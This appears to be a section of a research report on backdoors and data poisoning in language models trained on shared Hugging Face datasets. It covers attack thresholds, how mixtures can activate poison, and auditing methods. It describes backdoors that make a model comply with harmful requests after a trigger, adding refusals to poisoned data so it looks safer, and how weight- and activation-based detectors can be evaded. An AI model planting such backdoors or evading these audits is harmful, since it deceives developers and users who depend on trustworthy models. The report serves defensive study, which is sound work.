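| Dataset | Rows | Monthly downloads, Thought-Transfer paper | Downloads, Hugging Face listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts-114k | 228,000 | 76,000 | 92,200 |
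| NuminaMath-CoT | 860,000 | – | 53,600 |
| OpenR1-Math-220k | 450,000 | 14,000 | – |
| OpenMathReasoning | 5.7 million | 12,000 | – |
| Bespoke-Stratos-17k | 17,000 | 7,000 | 15,700 |
| Medical-O1-SFT | 90,000 | 6,000 | – |
| s1K | 1,000 | 2,000 | – |

These download counts don't show how many models trained on each dataset, because one automated job can download the same files every day. They also don't include indirect use, since someone who downloads only OpenThoughts2-1M still trains on data from OpenThoughts-114k.

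### What hubs check

Hugging Face scans uploaded files for malware and flags unsafe uses of pickle, a file format that can run code when someone opens it. Uploaders can sign their changes cryptographically, which helps to show who made them. Microsoft scans prominent models in its Foundry catalogue for malware.

These checks protect the downloader's computer, but they can't detect a planted advertisement because it is ordinary text. A signature shows which account uploaded the dataset, not whether the account's owner is honest or knew that the teacher had a backdoor.

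Official guidance has a similar limit. In May 2025 the NSA, CISA and FBI, together with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, published advice on securing AI data. They recommend recording where data came from and using digital signatures and cryptographic hashes to detect tampering. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character gives a different code. Comparing hashes would expose an altered copy of s1K if the downloader had the original's hash, but it would not reveal poison that was already there when the publisher computed the hash.

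### Demonstrations and real attacks

Researchers have put some poisoned datasets on Hugging Face for others to study. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) released five backdoored models and their training data with *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. In 2024, Sara Price uploaded a dataset that teaches a model to write a hostile sentence after a trigger, and the dataset's name describes both the trigger and the payload.

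Publishing a dataset under a name that identifies it as poisoned is not an attack, but the data could still do harm by accident. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) includes in its threat model a developer who adds poisoned data to a training set by mistake. Someone who merges hundreds of datasets automatically might not read their names.

Thought-Transfer is also a demonstration. The download figures show that an attacker could reach many developers this way, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it. Such an attack would be hard to notice, so a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that none had happened.

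### How much an attacker must control

An attacker whose dataset ends up in a training mixture controls only part of the student's data. Some attacks need only a fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is, while others need poisoned examples to make up a large share of the mixture.

Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that the success of a simple backdoor depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean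 text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Their fine-tuning results are more relevant to shared datasets. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack's success rate, which again depended on the number of poisoned examples. For every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. This probably helped the attack, because the model could learn from the contrast to comply only when the trigger was present. An attacker who publishes a dataset could include such refusals, which would also make it look safer.

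The covert preferences in *Phantom Transfer* depended on the share of poisoned examples instead. In the comparison described earlier, that share was 40%.

Suppose an attacker publishes 17,000 examples and a developer merges them into a mixture of one million. If 250 poisoned examples are enough for a backdoor, the attacker needs to poison only 1.5% of the published dataset, or 0.025% of the mixture. For a covert preference, even poisoning all 17,000 examples would affect only 1.7% of the mixture. Matching the 40% share would take 400,000 poisoned examples.

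The difference probably comes from the trigger. Clean examples don't contradict a backdoor, because they don't contain its trigger. A preference without a trigger affects answers to every kind of prompt, so clean answers to similar prompts counteract it. *Homeopathic Learning* cites an earlier experiment on subliminal learning in which the preference almost disappeared when an unbiased teacher wrote a quarter of the data.

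Dilution protects a developer less if the datasets in a mixture share a teacher. An attacker who gave a popular teacher a covert preference could influence most of a mixture without publishing any dataset. A developer who fine-tunes on one dataset at a time also loses some of this protection, because every example in one stage may be poisoned, however small that dataset is compared with the others.

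### When a mixture is worse than its parts

Datasets that seem safe when a developer tests them separately can be unsafe when merged. The German experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* showed that similar clean data can activate poisoned data that has no effect alone.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always appear together, so the student can't tell which of them goes with the planted trait. Clean examples of the same task show that the task alone doesn't. The model gives the fraction of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger:

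L = 1 / [ 1 + c/n(p) + c/(a + q · n(c)) ]

Here n(p) and n(c) are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers use 50 and 1,500 as example values.

With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind raises L to 76%, while adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The number of poisoned examples also limits L. With only 250, L could never exceed 14%, however much clean data the developer added.

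It took about 500 poisoned lists of numbers, mixed with 100,000 clean ones, to make Qwen3-8B answer in German when a prompt contained the trigger. The effect also occurs with text that has no hidden signals. When Clarke and colleagues trained the same model on 600 examples of archaic bird names, it adopted a 19th-century persona in 8% of its answers to prompts with the trigger. When they added 20,000 modern bird names to the training data, it did so in 72%.

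Very heavy dilution can still weaken a backdoor. The German backdoor weakened again when training batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example. In the one-million-example mixture, with batches of 32, the 250 poisoned examples would appear in about one batch in 125. But the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted survived heavy dilution, perhaps because the payload was visible in each poisoned example and gave the model a much stronger signal.

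Ordinary differences between datasets could also act as triggers by accident. If one teacher in a mixture has an unwanted trait and its publisher puts every question in a distinctive template, the student might learn to show the trait whenever it sees that template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before merging datasets, though they haven't tested this on a real mixture. In their German experiment, removing the names that separated poisoned prompts from clean ones stopped the effect in all nine set-ups.

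### Comparing the student before and after training

A mixture of datasets can affect a student differently than each dataset would alone, so developers need to test the finished student. They have one advantage over someone who downloads a suspect model, because they know the student's exact weights from before training.

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested ways to use that comparison on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor made the model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top. In 11 of 12 settings, a word naming the planted behaviour appeared in the first ten.

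The researchers knew which word to look for, so this is not a detection rate. An auditor would have to pick the word out from lists that also contain unrelated words. A related method searches for the trigger instead of the behaviour. It ranked the trigger just as highly in control models trained on the trigger with normal answers. An auditor would therefore still need to test whether a suspicious word changes the model's behaviour.

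No method in the comparison resisted every attempt to hide a backdoor. Methods that compare the models' outputs or internal activations on ordinary text failed when the researchers penalised the model for changing its behaviour on clean prompts. Methods that compare weights failed when the researchers rearranged the model's hidden units or trained only certain layers. These tricks all require control over training, which someone who only supplies a dataset doesn't have. Weight comparison may therefore suit downloaded datasets better than downloaded models. But a student trained on a million varied examples will also change in many legitimate ways, which could push the backdoor's words down the lists.

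A backdoor's failure to pass through clean data can help expose it. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a clean model to copy a suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy should learn the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then gave both models 518 groups of test prompts and looked for the groups on which the two differed most.

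The researchers scored the ten highest-ranked groups on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first. Across eight backdoored models, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The auditor doesn't need the exact trigger, because prompts on related subjects also stand out. But the researchers chose to include a few groups close to the triggers, and an auditor without such prompts would probably detect less. A trigger like T-MTB, made of words common in ordinary prompts, might also pass to the copy and go undetected.

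### Reconstructing the trigger

Finding an unknown trigger by brute force is rarely practical. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000ᵏ possible triggers of k tokens. For three tokens, that is about 27 trillion, and testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 850 years.

Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the search for a trigger by extracting training data from the model itself. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, so the scanner prompts the model to write freely 510 times with different settings and collects recurring phrases. It then tests whether each phrase draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, makes its output unusually predictable, and changes its answers. The scanner often doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it can be enough to activate the backdoor.

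The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence and five of six that produced insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, its false alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The researchers had made 45 of the 47 backdoored models, using two triggers. Other researchers had uploaded the remaining two to Hugging Face, and both had versions of the same fixed-sentence backdoor.

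These results may not carry over to inherited backdoors. A student that learned a backdoor from its teacher's probabilities on clean prompts was never trained on the trigger, so it has no poisoned examples to leak. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in one of their own models, even though its backdoor was planted with poisoned data. Microsoft describes the scanner as one part of a wider defence and warns that it works best when the payload is always the same.

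Other attempts have done worse. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, assumed that the defender already knew the attacker's aim. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two others never recovered it. Those two did make the models misbehave, but with general jailbreaks that an auditor could easily mistake for the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues reliably recovered triggers in toy models but recovered none in realistic ones.

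Published detection rates also depend on how the researchers planted the backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* found that existing detectors' success varied greatly with how intensively a model had trained on the poisoned data. A developer can also get a meaningful detection rate from the test backdoors suggested earlier for checking a cleaning method, by planting them in the same mixture at concentrations an attacker could plausibly reach.

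If a test finds a backdoor, the developer will want to know which dataset caused it. Retraining without each dataset in turn could implicate the wrong one, because removing a clean dataset might also make the backdoor disappear if its examples had taught the student to associate the behaviour with the trigger. Searching the datasets for a recovered trigger takes less compute and is less likely to mislead, provided that the trigger appears in the text.
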